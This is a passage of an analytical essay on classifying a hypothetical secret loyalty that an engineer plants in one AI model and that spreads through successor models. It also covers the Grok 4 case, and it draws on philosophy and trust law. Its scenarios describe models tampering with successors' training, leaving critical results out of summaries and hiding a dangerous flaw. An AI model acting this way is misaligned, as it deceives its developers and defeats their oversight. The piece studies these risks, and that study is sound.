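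Model 3 acquired the loyalty after the company had dismissed the engineer, and nobody had asked for it. Under the defence test, the case is now misalignment, because the engineer was already locked out and only a measure aimed at Model 2 could have stopped the transmission. Under the intention test, the answer depends on what she had in mind when she set the process going. If she wanted the loyalty to spread without her, the case is still misuse, because Model 3 is the result she intended. If she wanted only a private assistant for as long as she worked there, the case is no longer misuse, because nobody meant Model 3 to be loyal to her.

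The present-goal test depends on what the person who planted the loyalty wants now, while Model 2 is acting on her behalf. If she would be pleased to hear of it, she and the model share the goal. If she has come to regret the whole scheme, Model 2 is pursuing something that no person wants any more, and the case is misalignment by Grace's definition even though she is still alive.

The engineer is dead by the time Model 3 passes the loyalty to Model 4. No living person holds the goal, so the present-goal test now classifies the case as misalignment, whatever she once wanted. Whether a dead person's interests can still count as a goal is a separate question. The defence test also classifies it as misalignment. Her death makes no difference to the intention test, because a person can intend harm that happens after she dies, as someone does by planting a bomb with a long fuse. If she wanted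 the loyalty to spread by itself, Model 4 is as much a case of misuse as Model 2.

| Test or scheme | Model 2: she orders it | Model 3: dismissed, no order | Model 4: dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention test | Misuse | Misuse if she meant it to spread without her | Same as for Model 3 |
| Present-goal test | Misuse | Misuse if she still wants it, otherwise misalignment | Misalignment |
| Defence test | Misuse, though Model 1 also needs repair | Misalignment | Misalignment |
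| Wording of Shah and colleagues | Misuse and misalignment | Misalignment, and arguably still misuse because she modified Model 1 | Same as for Model 3 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Misuse | Malfunction | Malfunction |
| Slattery and colleagues | Human or "other"; intentional | AI; intentional | AI; intentional |

The tests differ on when misuse becomes misalignment. Under the defence test, the change comes when the company dismisses her. Under the present-goal test, it comes when she dies, or earlier if she changes her mind. Under the intention test, it never comes if she meant the loyalty to spread. Choosing between these answers requires an argument beyond the definitions themselves.

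The answers in the table also depend on knowing the whole story, but in practice the company would have only Model 4 and perhaps some old logs. The defence test is the easiest to apply with that evidence, because a company can usually establish whether anybody still has access. The intention test is harder because it needs evidence of what the woman, now dead, intended several models earlier.

### Grok 4, a loyalty without a tamperer

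The Grok 4 episode of July 2025 is a useful check on the definitions because it is a real case and, if its developer's account is right, nobody tampered with the model.

According to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025), the data scientist Jeremy Howard was the first to document Grok 4 consulting Elon Musk's views. He found that 54 of the 64 citations Grok gave for one question about Israel and Palestine referred to those views. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) describes a test in which the programmer Simon Willison and others asked the model which side it supported and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the conflict before it replied. It did not look Musk up when asked about the best type of mango.

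The model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives it, contained no instruction to do this. Willison, like xAI, traced the behavior to the model's knowledge of who had built it. When users asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok drew on a range of sources. In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, xAI said that the model reasons that an AI has no opinions, and then looks up what xAI or Musk has said "to align itself with the company".

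The wording effect fits that account, and so does the model's displayed reasoning, which included the remark that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence" (quoted in The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*). But outsiders could not confirm the account in full. xAI had not published a system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a new model, so they could not check whether something in the training had pushed Grok towards its owner.

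Grok's behavior is also a weak form of loyalty. It looked up Musk's opinions, which falls short of advancing his interests, and it did so in reasoning that users could read. An engineer planting a loyalty would be unlikely to choose that design.

If xAI's account is true, the intention test rules out misuse, because nobody meant this to happen. Under the defence test, the case counts as misalignment. There was no one to lock out, and xAI responded by changing the model's instructions to require answers based on independent analysis, not the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also said it was working on a fix to the underlying model. The result of the present-goal test is less clear. By xAI's account, Grok was trying to do what its company wanted and guessed wrong, which sounds more like an accident in Grace's sense than an AI with a goal of its own. The case fits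 Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment more easily. One of their examples is an assistant that judges an argument good or bad according to what the user has said about it, and Grok did something similar with its owner's views.

If someone at xAI had secretly arranged the behaviour in training, the searches, the citations and the mango answer could all have been the same, but the case would count as misuse under the intention test. The result of that test can therefore depend entirely on facts that never show in the model's behaviour.

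*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* separates a motivation's origin from its content. Its four examples cover every combination of origin (planted or accidental) and content (a loyalty or something else). Model 1 has a planted loyalty. Grok 4, if xAI is right, has an accidental one, and the essay suggests how it could have arisen. In some training environments, pleasing the head of the company may have been a good proxy for whatever earned reward. Loyalty to one's makers is also a simple goal for a model that knows who made it, and a common trait among the people and fictional characters in its training text.

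All of these routes lead to a principal whom the model has heard a lot about, so they are unlikely to produce loyalty to an obscure engineer. The essay concludes that a loyalty is less incriminating the more prominent its principal is in the training data. A model's deference to Elon Musk proves little about anyone's conduct, but if Model 4 favours a little-known former employee, that is good evidence that somebody planted the preference. If accidental loyalties turn out to be common, though, planted ones will be harder to recognise, especially where the principal is famous.

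Model 3 fits neither row of the grid. Its loyalty did not emerge by accident, because Model 2 put it there to serve a goal. It also did not come from an attacker in the essay's sense, someone outside the training pipeline who has to get in through a point the defenders control and tends to leave traces there. Model 2 was part of the pipeline, doing work the company had assigned to it. The grid needs a third row for motivations that one model plants in another, and Pistillo and colleagues' account of how much training pipeline work agents now do suggests that real cases may arise.

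The essay's terms also divide cases differently from the three tests. It calls a goal that an attacker plants "intentional misalignment", so by its terms Model 1 is a case of misalignment that a person caused. Yet it calls it "classical misuse" when an attacker gives a model one narrow goal, such as breaking into a particular bank account. The difference seems to be how much the attacker leaves to the model. An attacker with a narrow goal relies on the model not to pursue it too hard, while the kind of loyalty the engineer planted is meant to guide whatever the model does.

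### Objections to the whole division

Several writers think the categories themselves are the problem, and that sorting cases more carefully won't help. The categories are still in use, however, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists misuse, misalignment and structural risks among the common ways of dividing the subject. It also argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, which fits the engineer's situation on the day she was dismissed.

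Grace sets out her definitions to show that they can fail. She imagines Bob, who is deciding whether to buy an AI that plans business strategy. Having one will make the difference between a thriving business and a struggling one. Bob suspects that if everybody buys such systems, they will control everything within a few hundred years, but he buys one anyway. The systems eventually spend all the resources in the universe on keeping many twenty-first-century businesses nominally successful. The AI's values won, which suggests misalignment. But this happened only because people like Bob knowingly chose it, which suggests misuse, and legislators or the technology's makers may have left the choice to Bob by accident. Grace concludes that outcomes come from several parties' choices together, so it may make no sense to trace them to one party's values. She thinks this is a natural way for things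 to go wrong in an economy, not just a corner case.

Her point also applies to Model 3, whose loyalty would not exist without both the engineer's tampering and Model 2's initiative. It applies less well to the case as a whole, because Bob and his AI act in the same transaction, whereas the engineer and the models act one after another, so an investigator can at least examine each transmission separately. That is some reason to label each step separately and to distrust any single label for the whole chain.

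In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the computer scientist David Krueger objects to treating accident and misuse as the only kinds of existential risk ("x-risk") from AI. He argues that "accident" suggests something nobody could have foreseen and "misuse" suggests a supervillain. He expects most of the danger to come instead from people who deploy AI recklessly because they benefit while others bear the risk, much as with climate change. In the engineer's case, "misuse" and "misalignment" both draw attention away from the company's carelessness in letting Model 2 work on Model 3 without enough checks.

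Rohin Shah, later first author on the Google DeepMind paper, replied that the connotations can be the opposite. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, while "structural" suggests to him that no particular person or organisation was at fault.

In another reply, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the idea behind the dichotomy was natural, even if the terms were poor. When an AI does something terrible, either its developers intended it or they didn't. Some cases are both, as when someone tries to become a dictator but fails to make the AI obey. He would count these as accidents, because what you wanted doesn't matter "if you're completely unable to achieve that goal". By this rule, the engineer's case counts as intended if Model 4 still serves her interests as she would have wished, and as an accident if the loyalty has decayed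 into a habit of treating her as special. However, Bensinger refers to what "the developers" intended, and the engineer was one developer among many, most of whom would have been appalled.

Krueger asked him whether "intend" meant that people sought an outcome or only that it was a known or predictable result of what they did. The engineer may not have sought Model 3's loyalty, but anyone who makes a model loyal and then lets it help build other models could predict something like it. In the same discussion, the researcher Steven Byrnes defended a distinction between an AI that does what its designers specifically intended and one that does what they never wanted, calling it "pretty solid", though not rock solid. But he also gave a case that fitted neither "accident" nor "misuse", in which two countries each tell their AI to win a war and everyone dies in the crossfire. Krueger answered that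 intentions are perhaps best thought of as "incomplete specifications". If he is right, the engineer's intention may have covered the next model but not Model 3. The "if" in the table would then have no answer, even for someone who knew exactly what she intended.

Richard Ngo would drop the distinction. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, based on work he did at OpenAI, he argues that as AI systems become agents, misusing one will mean telling it to do something by itself, a process that looks the same as misalignment "except for the very first bit". The technical work also overlaps. Monitoring what users ask for and monitoring what an AI does take much of the same machinery. Detecting deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well until some situation leads it to change course, is much like finding a backdoor, because in each case the defender is looking for unknown inputs that would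 make the model behave quite differently.

He therefore proposes thinking in terms of a "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately. The engineer and Model 1 might be one. He says defenders usually do not need to know whether the humans or the AIs are in charge. A coalition that loses its only human member would presumably remain a coalition. The definition covers only grabs for power, so it would leave out an engineer who only wanted the models to make her rich.

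Ngo and the Google DeepMind paper disagree on a factual question, how much the defences against hostile people differ from those against hostile models. Both are partly right. Shah and colleagues include monitoring and limits on access in their plans for both misuse and misalignment. But their main defence against misuse is to keep bad actors away from dangerous capabilities, which does nothing about Model 4, where no bad actor remains. The engineer's case partly supports Ngo on detection, since an auditor facing Model 4 must make the same search whether its loyalty came from a person or from a flaw in training. The search becomes a little easier if the auditor learns something about the person, as it did in Lamerton and Roger's audits once the auditor knew the principal's name.

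## What a loyalty can mean once its principal is gone

Whether Model 4 is a case of misuse depends partly on whose goal it pursues after the engineer's death, and "loyal to the engineer" is too vague to answer that. The model could obey her, look after her interests, serve whoever has her job, or have her goals as its own. These loyalties may all produce the same behavior while she works at the company. The behavior starts to differ when the company dismisses her, and differs more after she dies.

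The differences are easier to see if we give her specific goals. Suppose she has invented a way of testing models for dangerous flaws before release and believes it is better than the company's own. She hopes the whole industry will adopt it, and she would also like to be rich.

### Four things the model might aim at

Model 2 might aim only to obey her. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* calls the resulting behaviour "differential corrigibility", meaning that the model does a task much better, or ignores limits it would normally respect, when it believes the task comes from its principal. After her dismissal, such a model gets no more orders, so it may wait or keep following the last one. But she ordered only that Model 1 pass the loyalty to Model 2, which was done before she left. Unless she worded the order to cover every later model,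 an obedient Model 2 had no reason to touch Model 3, so what it did is evidence that it was doing more than obeying. Her death makes little further difference to an obedient model, which may never learn of it because a private employee's death need not appear in its training text.

Model 2 might instead aim to advance her interests as it understands them, which fits the case better. It then carries on after her dismissal, but she can no longer correct it or do much to help it. According to the essay, a loyal model has an advantage over a model whose goal nobody shares, because it can use its principal's money, authority and contacts. The engineer loses much of that with her job. Model 2 now has to decide whether to promote her testing method, get her reinstated or punish the manager who dismissed her, because she never told it which she would prefer. Her death rules out reinstatement, but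 her method can still become standard.

A loyalty can also attach to an office or an organisation. If a tamperer heads the testing team and makes the model loyal to whoever holds that post, her dismissal passes the loyalty to her replacement, who may know nothing about it. The model would then put the replacement's wishes above hers. A tamperer acting for herself has little reason to plant this kind of loyalty, though one working for a government might. One person's death doesn't end such a loyalty. But if the company merges two teams or two people claim the same office, the model must decide who its principal is.

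A politician usually comes with an office and a programme, so it is hard to tell which of the three a model has learned to serve. Lamerton and Roger intended the implanted loyalty for one named politician, but one variant also favoured similar politicians, so it may have learned to serve a type of politician.

The remaining possibility is that the model has directly adopted her goal of making the testing method standard. That goal doesn't depend on her, so her dismissal and death don't change it.

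### Wanting whatever she wants, or wanting the thing itself

Philosophers use two Latin terms to distinguish serving the engineer's interests from sharing her goal. A model is loyal *de dicto* ("about what is said") if it aims to do whatever she wants. It promotes her testing method only because she currently wants that. A model is aligned with her *de re* ("about the thing") if it aims to get the method adopted, which she happens to want too. In the essay's example, the principal cares about animal welfare. One AI cares about animals for their own sake, while another helps them because the principal wants it to.

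The two models can behave differently once she changes her mind. Suppose that a year after her dismissal she finds a serious fault in the method and gives up on it. If this news reaches the de dicto model, it stops promoting the method. The de re model keeps promoting it and, if she campaigns against the method, has a reason to work against her.

The essay counts only the de dicto model as secretly loyal. Its footnote on the distinction doesn't explain why, but the rest of the essay suggests a reason. Most of what sets a loyalty apart from other hidden goals comes from its reference to a person. A de dicto model has to identify its principal and find out what she wants now, it inherits her scruples, and it has her as an ally. A de re model has none of these features, so it is much like any other model with a hidden goal. The essay puts planted worldviews in a separate category and expects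 them to be rare, partly because people who can't fully state their own values will struggle to install them. A loyal model can learn its principal's values as it goes along.

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines loyalty less strictly, by whether someone caused the model to advance an actor's interests. A de re model might qualify for as long as the method's success was good for her. In the essay's usage, a Model 4 that had come to want the method for its own sake would no longer be loyal to anybody.

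An auditor could try to tell the four aims apart by changing what Model 4 believes about the engineer. The essay suggests that defenders might do this by training a model on invented documents or by pretending to be its principal. Each aim should produce different reactions, at least if the model does not see through the test.

| Model 4's aim | It learns that she gave up on the method | It learns that she has died | A stranger types her password |
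|---|---|---|---|
| To obey her | No change until an order arrives | It waits, or keeps to its last order | It obeys, unless it knows she is dead |
| To advance her interests | It stops promoting the method | It continues if it thinks her interests outlast her | It cooperates, but may balk at requests that would hurt her |
| To serve her office | No change, unless she still holds the office | It serves the next holder | It obeys only if the password belongs to the office |
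| To see the method adopted | It keeps promoting the method | No change | It has no reason to obey |

### A password without its owner

The essay treats a password as evidence of who is typing, which other evidence can outweigh. If Model 3 knows the engineer is dead, it should suspect fraud when a message contains her password. Otherwise, a colleague who finds the password in her notes can pass for her. The essay also mentions checks that are harder for an impostor to pass, such as asking about things only she would know or recognising her writing style, but after her death any message that passes them comes from someone else.

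A model that cares about its principal's interests is harder to take over than one that only obeys, because it has a reason to refuse if the finder asks it to wreck her reputation. Requests she might have made would fool it more easily, and a finder who knew her would know what those were.

The engineer could also have designed the model so that its principal is whoever types the password. A finder who typed it would then be deceiving nobody, and a thief could take over the model while the engineer was still at her desk. On Banerjee's view, such a model was never loyal to her. Whichever design she chose, if a finder gives harmful orders, the case again involves a living person with a bad intention, and that person may have no connection with the engineer.

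Someone might be able to influence Model 4 without the password. *Secret loyalties likely raise remote influenceability*, a 2026 post, argues that planting a broad loyalty probably makes a model more responsive to other distant parties who could credibly reward it, and that removing the loyalty later may not undo this. The argument concerns very capable models, which can work out what people they have never dealt with want and what those people could offer them. If the argument is right, Model 4 might come to serve somebody the engineer had never heard of.

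### Whether the loyalty needs a living principal

The essay holds that a loyalty requires a principal who is alive and mentally able to form preferences, because a loyal model serves whatever its principal's interests are and so must keep track of them. This is part of a fairly reassuring argument that an AI loyal to a chief executive could not kill all humans, as an AI with an alien goal might, because it would need the chief executive alive. If this is right, the engineer's death leaves Model 4 with a goal that no longer refers to anything.

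But the same passage of the essay lists the principal's family, associates and legacy among his interests, and all of these can outlast him. People have wishes about what happens after they die, and an executor can carry them out without further instructions. A dead person's wishes are even easier to track in one respect, since they no longer change. The essay seems right about the wishes the engineer would have formed later, but wrong about those she already had. The real loss is that nobody can tell Model 4 when it has misread her. The reassuring argument also gets weaker, because a model loyal to a dead woman doesn't need to keep anybody alive to supply preferences. Only her concern for the people she left behind, and whatever scruples of hers the model has on record, would still restrain it.

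Philosophers have disputed since ancient times whether her old wishes are still interests of hers. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because we are gone by the time it arrives. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on death sets out how the argument extends to everything that happens afterwards. On this argument, an event can affect a person only by having a causal effect on her, which it cannot do while she does not exist. Causes also do not work backwards in time, so nothing that happens after her death can affect her, either then or earlier. If this is right, nothing Model 4 does after the engineer's death can be good or bad for her.

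Thomas Nagel thought that things we never experience can still be bad for us. In his view, a man whose friends betray and ridicule him behind his back is unfortunate even if he never finds out, and breaking a deathbed promise injures the dead man in a similar way. In *Posthumous Harm*, a survey of the arguments, Heathwood (2025) points out that the betrayed man exists while his friends are laughing at him, but the dead man does not exist when someone breaks the promise. Anyone who thinks the dead have interests must therefore explain who has them, and when. Ernest Partridge thought this was impossible because, as *The interests of the dead* summarises him, interests require somebody to bear them, and after death nobody is left.

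Joel Feinberg at first held that posthumous harm falls on a person's interests, which can outlive her. He gave this up in 1984 because it treated each interest as if it were "a little person in its own right", and adopted the view George Pitcher defended that year, that the harm falls on the person while she is alive. Suppose Model 4 bungles its work and the industry rejects the testing method for good. That makes it true that a wish the engineer held years earlier was never going to come true, and on Pitcher's view she was worse off then, though nobody knew it.

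Critics say that Pitcher's view requires later events to cause earlier ones. Heathwood replies with the case of Mia, who announces that she is smoking her last cigarette but smokes again five years later. The later cigarette makes it true that the earlier one was not her last, without causing any change in it. Richard Brandt's example of a six-year-old who wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday on a roller coaster is harder to answer. By fifty he no longer wants to, just as the dead no longer want anything, and skipping the ride seems to do him no harm.

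Derek Parfit replies, according to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Death* (2002), that only some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone who wants a walk this evening wants it only if she still feels like it by then, but nobody's wish to be cremated depends on still having that wish when the time comes. Heathwood doubts that this is enough, because missing the ride still seems harmless even if the boy had insisted that he wanted it whatever he felt at fifty. Heathwood leaves the question open.

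Parfit's distinction applies to the engineer's wishes. She presumably wanted to be rich only while she was alive to spend the money, but she may have wanted her method to become standard whether or not she lived to see it. So even if Pitcher is right, only some of what Model 2 did for her still serves her in Model 4's time. If Model 4 keeps accumulating money for her after her death, and she had no heirs she cared about, it serves nobody on any of these views.

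Model 4's behavior after the engineer dies depends on what it has learned to include in "her interests". It learned this from human writing, which is full of wills and last requests. Luper, a philosopher who sides with Pitcher, notes that people go to great lengths to carry out the final wishes of the dead. A model trained on their writing would probably keep serving the engineer too. The dispute between Pitcher and Epicurus affects only how to describe that behavior. If Pitcher is right, Model 4 may still be pursuing a goal of the engineer's, and if Epicurus is right, it is pursuing only its own idea of her interests.

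### How the law limits the wishes of the dead

Courts have long had to decide how far the dead may direct the living. Under the traditional common-law rule against perpetuities, a private gift is void unless it is certain to take effect or fail within 21 years of the death of someone who was alive when the donor made it. A gift to the first of the donor's descendants to walk on the Moon would be void, because that descendant might not be born for centuries. Many American states have loosened or abolished the rule, and England now uses a fixed period of 125 years.

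No such limit applies to the engineer's loyalty, and a limit measured in human lifetimes would not restrain it much. If the company trained a new generation of models every year, the loyalty could pass through 21 generations after her death before the traditional period ran out.

Charitable trusts can last forever, so they sometimes outlive the purpose their founder chose, as LawShelf's *Modification of Charitable Trusts* explains. English courts developed the doctrine of cy-près, from the Norman French for "as near as possible", to deal with this. *Beyond Donor Intent*, an article on burdensome gifts, attributes the problem to changes in society that no donor can foresee, which eventually make it irrational to obey the "dead hand".

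Vermont Statutes' *Cy pres* section allows a trustee, any interested person or the Attorney General to bring a cy-près case. New Hampshire General Court's *Cy Pres* provision excludes the founder from the interested persons who may do so. The court must then find that the trust's purpose has failed, which under Utah Code's *Cy pres* section means that it has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful. Traditionally, according to the New York Community Trust (2024), the court also had to find that the donor had a general intent beyond the specific purpose, and then choose the nearest substitute. Modern courts don't take "as near as possible" literally, and Utah requires only that the new use be consistent with the founder's charitable purposes.

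Suppose models change so much that the engineer's method no longer finds any flaws. If she had left a charitable trust to promote it, a trustee could ask a court to redirect the money to a better way of making models safe. The trustee would have to prove that the method had failed, and a judge with no stake in the outcome would decide what she had cared about more generally. Model 4, by contrast, decides by itself whether the method has failed, what she really wanted and what to do instead, and nobody can argue the other side because nobody knows that the question has come up.

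The comparison has limits because cy-près preserves public purposes that were lawful to begin with, and no court would adapt a secret plan to make models serve an employee. Still, the traditional requirement of a general intent is a useful check on a model's reasoning. If she cared about testing only because the method was hers, there is no wider purpose for Model 4 to serve, and the loyalty should lapse with the method. A model disposed to carry on will tend to look for a wider purpose anyway.

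### Drift from Model 2 to Model 4

Reinterpretation can also go wrong gradually. Model 2 has learned from Model 1 that the engineer wants her method to become standard. When staff ask it to compare testing methods, it slightly favours hers, which would delight her.

By the time of Model 3, critics have begun publishing the method's failures. Model 3 reasons that the criticism hurts her, so it leaves the worst results out of the summaries it writes. She might have had qualms, but she was proud of the method and might have gone along with it.

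Model 4 discovers that her method misses a new kind of dangerous flaw. Publishing this would discredit the method and her name, so Model 4 hides the discovery, and companies release models with the flaw. She invented the method to prevent such releases, and she would disown what Model 4 is doing.

Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about scheming AI systems, describes a schemer's central aim as propagating its goals or goals "suitably similar" to them. If each model accepts a successor whose goal is similar enough to its own, the small differences can add up, and the last goal may be nothing like the first.

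A model may keep trying to serve the engineer but misunderstand her, or it may lose its loyalty to her and keep only a preference for the method. Copying makes the second change more likely. If Model 4 learns from Model 3's output, its training data repeatedly praises a testing method but hardly ever shows on whose behalf. Model 4 could easily pick up the preference without the loyalty behind it, turning a de dicto loyalty into a de re goal. If the loyalty instead decays like many of the backdoors that Huang and colleagues planted, the model will still be loyal to the engineer but will no longer retain what she wanted.

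The essay gives one reason to expect a planted loyalty to drift less than a goal that emerged by accident. The tamperer chose the goal from the top down, so the goal comes with ready-made concepts that the model can reason with. Those concepts help Model 1, and perhaps any later model that receives the goal in words, but they do little for a model that can learn only from its predecessor's behaviour. Nobody has measured this drift over several generations, so the sequence above shows only how it could happen.

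It is unclear when the goal stops being hers. Judged by its origin, it never does, since none of the models would be promoting the method if she had not tampered with Model 1. Her approval is a better guide, but it depends on whether the model considers her as she was when she planted the loyalty, as she was when she left the company, or as she would have been after reading the critics. The essay lists about ten such versions of a principal, some of them jokes, and does not choose between them.

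A more workable test is whether evidence about her would still change what the model does. Suppose an auditor shows Model 4 a letter in which she wrote that she would rather see the method abandoned than hide a single flaw. If Model 4 then reveals the flaw it has been hiding, it had misread her badly but was still loyal to her. If it accepts that the letter is genuine and still hides the flaw, the goal is no longer hers, which strengthens the case for calling it misalignment. By this test, a model could promote her method exactly as she would have wished without being loyal to her.

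The test would be hard to run on Model 4. The engineer was a private person who may have left no such letter, so the auditor would probably have to forge one. Model 4 could then correctly dismiss it as a fake.

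## The arguments for calling it misuse and for calling it misalignment

Suppose the auditors are lucky and the engineer did leave such a letter. Model 4 reads it and reveals the flaw it had been hiding, which shows that it was loyal to her all along and had only misunderstood her. People could still disagree about whether to call the case misuse, because of what the engineer did to Model 1, or misalignment, because of what Model 4 now does with nobody directing it.

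### The argument for misuse

The case for misuse rests on what a person deliberately did.

1. If a deliberate human act explains an incident, the incident is of the same kind as the act.
2. The engineer's tampering explains Model 4's loyalty, because without it Model 4 would have none.
3. Losing control of what she started does not undo what she did.
4. The tampering was misuse, so Model 4's loyalty is misuse too.

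The claim that losing control doesn't rule out misuse is the easiest to defend. A man who poisons a village well can't get the poison out, and he may be dead before anyone drinks. The maker of a time bomb gives up control on purpose. Nobody would call the deaths in either case accidents.

Unlike a well or a bomb, however, Model 2 made a choice. A computer worm is a closer comparison, because it copies itself from machine to machine without further help, and people still treat its release as an attack by its author. But a worm spreads as its author programmed it to. The engineer gave Model 1 an aim and an order that covered Model 2, and Model 2 had to work out for itself that Model 3's training mattered to her.

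In *AI Integrity*, Dave Banerjee and Onni Aarne write that an attacker may plant a simple backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty by technically identical means. The difference then lies in how capable the model is. If they are right, the engineer could tamper with a weak model and a strong one in the same way, but the weak one would be like the poisoned well, while the strong one would look for successors to make loyal. The argument for misuse classes both cases together because her act is the same, so it can't account for the difference between them.

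Her tampering was certainly necessary. Models that become loyal by accident will probably become loyal to somebody famous, so a loyalty to an obscure engineer would hardly have arisen without her. Banerjee, in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, goes further and holds that a secret loyalty exists only if some specific principal has managed to instil it. (Model 3 fits this claim only if the engineer can instil a loyalty in a model she never touched.)

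But the company's training process was just as necessary, because Model 3 would have been clean if the company had not let Model 2 help build it. Investigators still blame a fire on the match rather than the oxygen, because oxygen is also present in rooms that don't burn. Similarly, AI companies routinely have models help build other models, and this practice would not have produced a loyalty to her if Model 2 had been clean.

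This reply gets weaker as the arrangement looks less sensible. Pistillo and colleagues quote an admission from the industry that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand, or rely on a model's help with tasks that affect the integrity of tests. Such carelessness affects who deserves blame but doesn't change the kind of incident, just as a theft is still a theft if the bank left its vault open.

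A better objection is that her act explains why the loyalty exists and why it is to her, but not why Model 4 has it. Her order to Model 1 would have had no effect if the company had never let models work on other models. The loyalty also spread through the initiative of Models 2 and 3, and all the harm that Model 4 does depends on that spread.

The engineer may also never have thought about Model 3. Perhaps she wanted only a helper that would survive the next upgrade. The argument still applies even if she didn't intend the spread, because it requires only that a deliberate act explain the spread, and she tampered with Model 1 deliberately. If someone poisons one person's drink and kills two people, the second death is not an accident either. This makes the argument broader than the intention test, which classes Models 3 and 4 as misuse only if she meant the loyalty to continue without her.

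This argument is too broad, though. Banerjee describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code, with nothing in the data about values. The models became broadly evil, endorsing violence and asserting that AIs should enslave humans. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. Suppose a saboteur did the same to a company's coding model, hoping only to make its code easier to break into. The insecure code is misuse. If the model then set out to harm people, the argument would class that as misuse too, because the saboteur's deliberate act explains it, even though he never wanted it.

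One way to repair the argument is to count as misuse only outcomes of the general sort the person wanted. Model 3 then qualifies even if the engineer never thought of it, since a model loyal to her is the sort of thing she wanted. Model 4 qualifies if the loyalty reached it largely intact. If the goal has drifted until Model 4 cares only about her testing method, and hides flaws that she would have published, she is in the same position as the saboteur. The saboteur's case shows that a causal link to a bad act is not enough, so it doesn't help to point out that a well is still poisoned after the poison breaks down into a different one.

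With this repair, the argument is sound for Model 2 and good for Model 3. Whether it holds for Model 4 depends on how far the goal has drifted.

### The argument for misalignment

The opposing argument looks at who is in charge when the harm occurs.

1. A person misuses an AI system only while she can direct it, or at least call it off.
2. Since the engineer's dismissal, nobody has been able to direct the loyal models or call them off.
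3. The models pursue a goal that their developer did not intend, and they now do the tampering themselves.
4. Harm from such a goal, when nobody is misusing the system, is misalignment.
5. So the case is misalignment from Model 3 onwards.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, give some support to the idea that misuse requires control. Writing about catastrophes that might involve future AI agents better than people at virtually every kind of intellectual work, they argue that an operator who can't get such an agent to act reliably on her goals can't use it to carry out a deliberate plan. This creates a trade-off, because techniques that make a system do what people want can also make it more useful to people with bad aims.

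They also adopt a distinction from earlier work between static and dynamic alignment. A system is statically aligned with someone if its goals match hers now, whether or not they still match after hers change. It is dynamically aligned if its goals keep matching hers as hers change. Dynamic alignment allows more misuse, and more sophisticated misuse, because she can rely on the system at every step of a long plan.

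While the engineer worked at the company, she could tell Model 1 whenever she changed her mind, so it could stay dynamically aligned with her. After her dismissal, Model 2 had only what it had last learned about her, so its alignment could only be static. If she gave up on her testing method and Model 2 never learned of it, it would go on promoting the method against her wishes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that static alignment may quickly turn into misalignment. On their account, her ability to misuse the models would have faded as the models' information about her went out of date.

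However, misuse doesn't always require control. They allow that partial alignment may be enough for a single instance of misuse, which could be catastrophic by itself if the system is very powerful. An engineer who planned only to plant the loyalty and let it run would need no control afterwards. So losing control ends misuse only if the misuse depended on giving the model orders. This engineer seems to have meant to give orders, since she arranged for Model 1 to recognise her password, which would be of little use if she wanted the model to run without her.

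The claim that nobody can direct the models holds unless a stranger finds that password. It also fits how people who worry about AI escaping human control describe that risk. Pistillo and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer control an AI system and its effects, temporarily or permanently. While the engineer was giving Model 1 orders, a human controlled it, though the wrong one. On a literal reading of the definition, loss of control began the day the company dismissed her.

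The claim that the models do the tampering is easier to challenge, because nobody has observed a model deliberately passing a loyalty to its successor. This is only an assumption in the engineer's case. If the loyalty had instead reached Model 3 through hidden signals in text that Model 2 wrote, as the liking for owls did, nobody would have tampered with Model 3. The poisoned well would then be a nearly exact comparison, and the argument for misuse would regain much of the strength it lost when Model 2 started making choices. An investigator choosing between the two arguments therefore has to find out how the loyalty got from one model to the next.

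The argument for misalignment also gets some support from what could happen when the company retrains. According to Banerjee, catching one misaligned model doesn't solve misalignment, because the next training run may produce another for the same reasons. Locking out an attacker, by contrast, does make retraining safer. Model 4 is more like the misaligned model. If the company trains its replacement with Model 3's help, the replacement may well be loyal too, and the company has already removed the engineer. But the cause here, Model 3, is easier to identify. A company with an ordinary misaligned model may not know what went wrong in its training.

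### Whether the attacker changes at Model 3

Security researchers usually classify attacks by the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne name four main threats to the integrity of AI systems: nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations. The engineer is an insider, an employee with legitimate access. They describe a misaligned AI agent as a system that develops goals at odds with its developers' intentions during training. They say such an agent might tamper with the training of a successor "to propagate its misaligned objectives", as Model 2 does with Model 3.

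They also compare the actors' motives, access, constraints and likely consequences if caught. The table shows Model 2 alongside their descriptions of the insider and the misaligned agent.

| | Insider | Misaligned AI agent | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Ideology, recruitment by a foreign state, or a personal grievance | Goals that emerged from training | A goal that an insider planted |
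| Access | Direct, to training infrastructure and data | Direct, to training infrastructure and data | Direct, through the work the company gives it |
| Constraints | Its own access and expertise | The environment it runs in | The environment it runs in |
| If caught | Criminal prosecution | Retraining, modification or decommissioning | Retraining, modification or decommissioning |

Model 2 matches the misaligned agent in everything except its motive, and its motive fits neither description. Banerjee and Aarne plainly mean goals that nobody chose, though their wording could be stretched to cover Model 2's goal, which it acquired during training while Model 1 was helping to build it.

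Their categories can overlap, so the case could count as both misuse and misalignment. They note that insiders overlap with nation-states when an intelligence service recruits a company's staff. A recruited employee's sabotage is both an insider's act and the state's attack. Model 2 could likewise be a misaligned agent whose tampering is also the engineer's attack.

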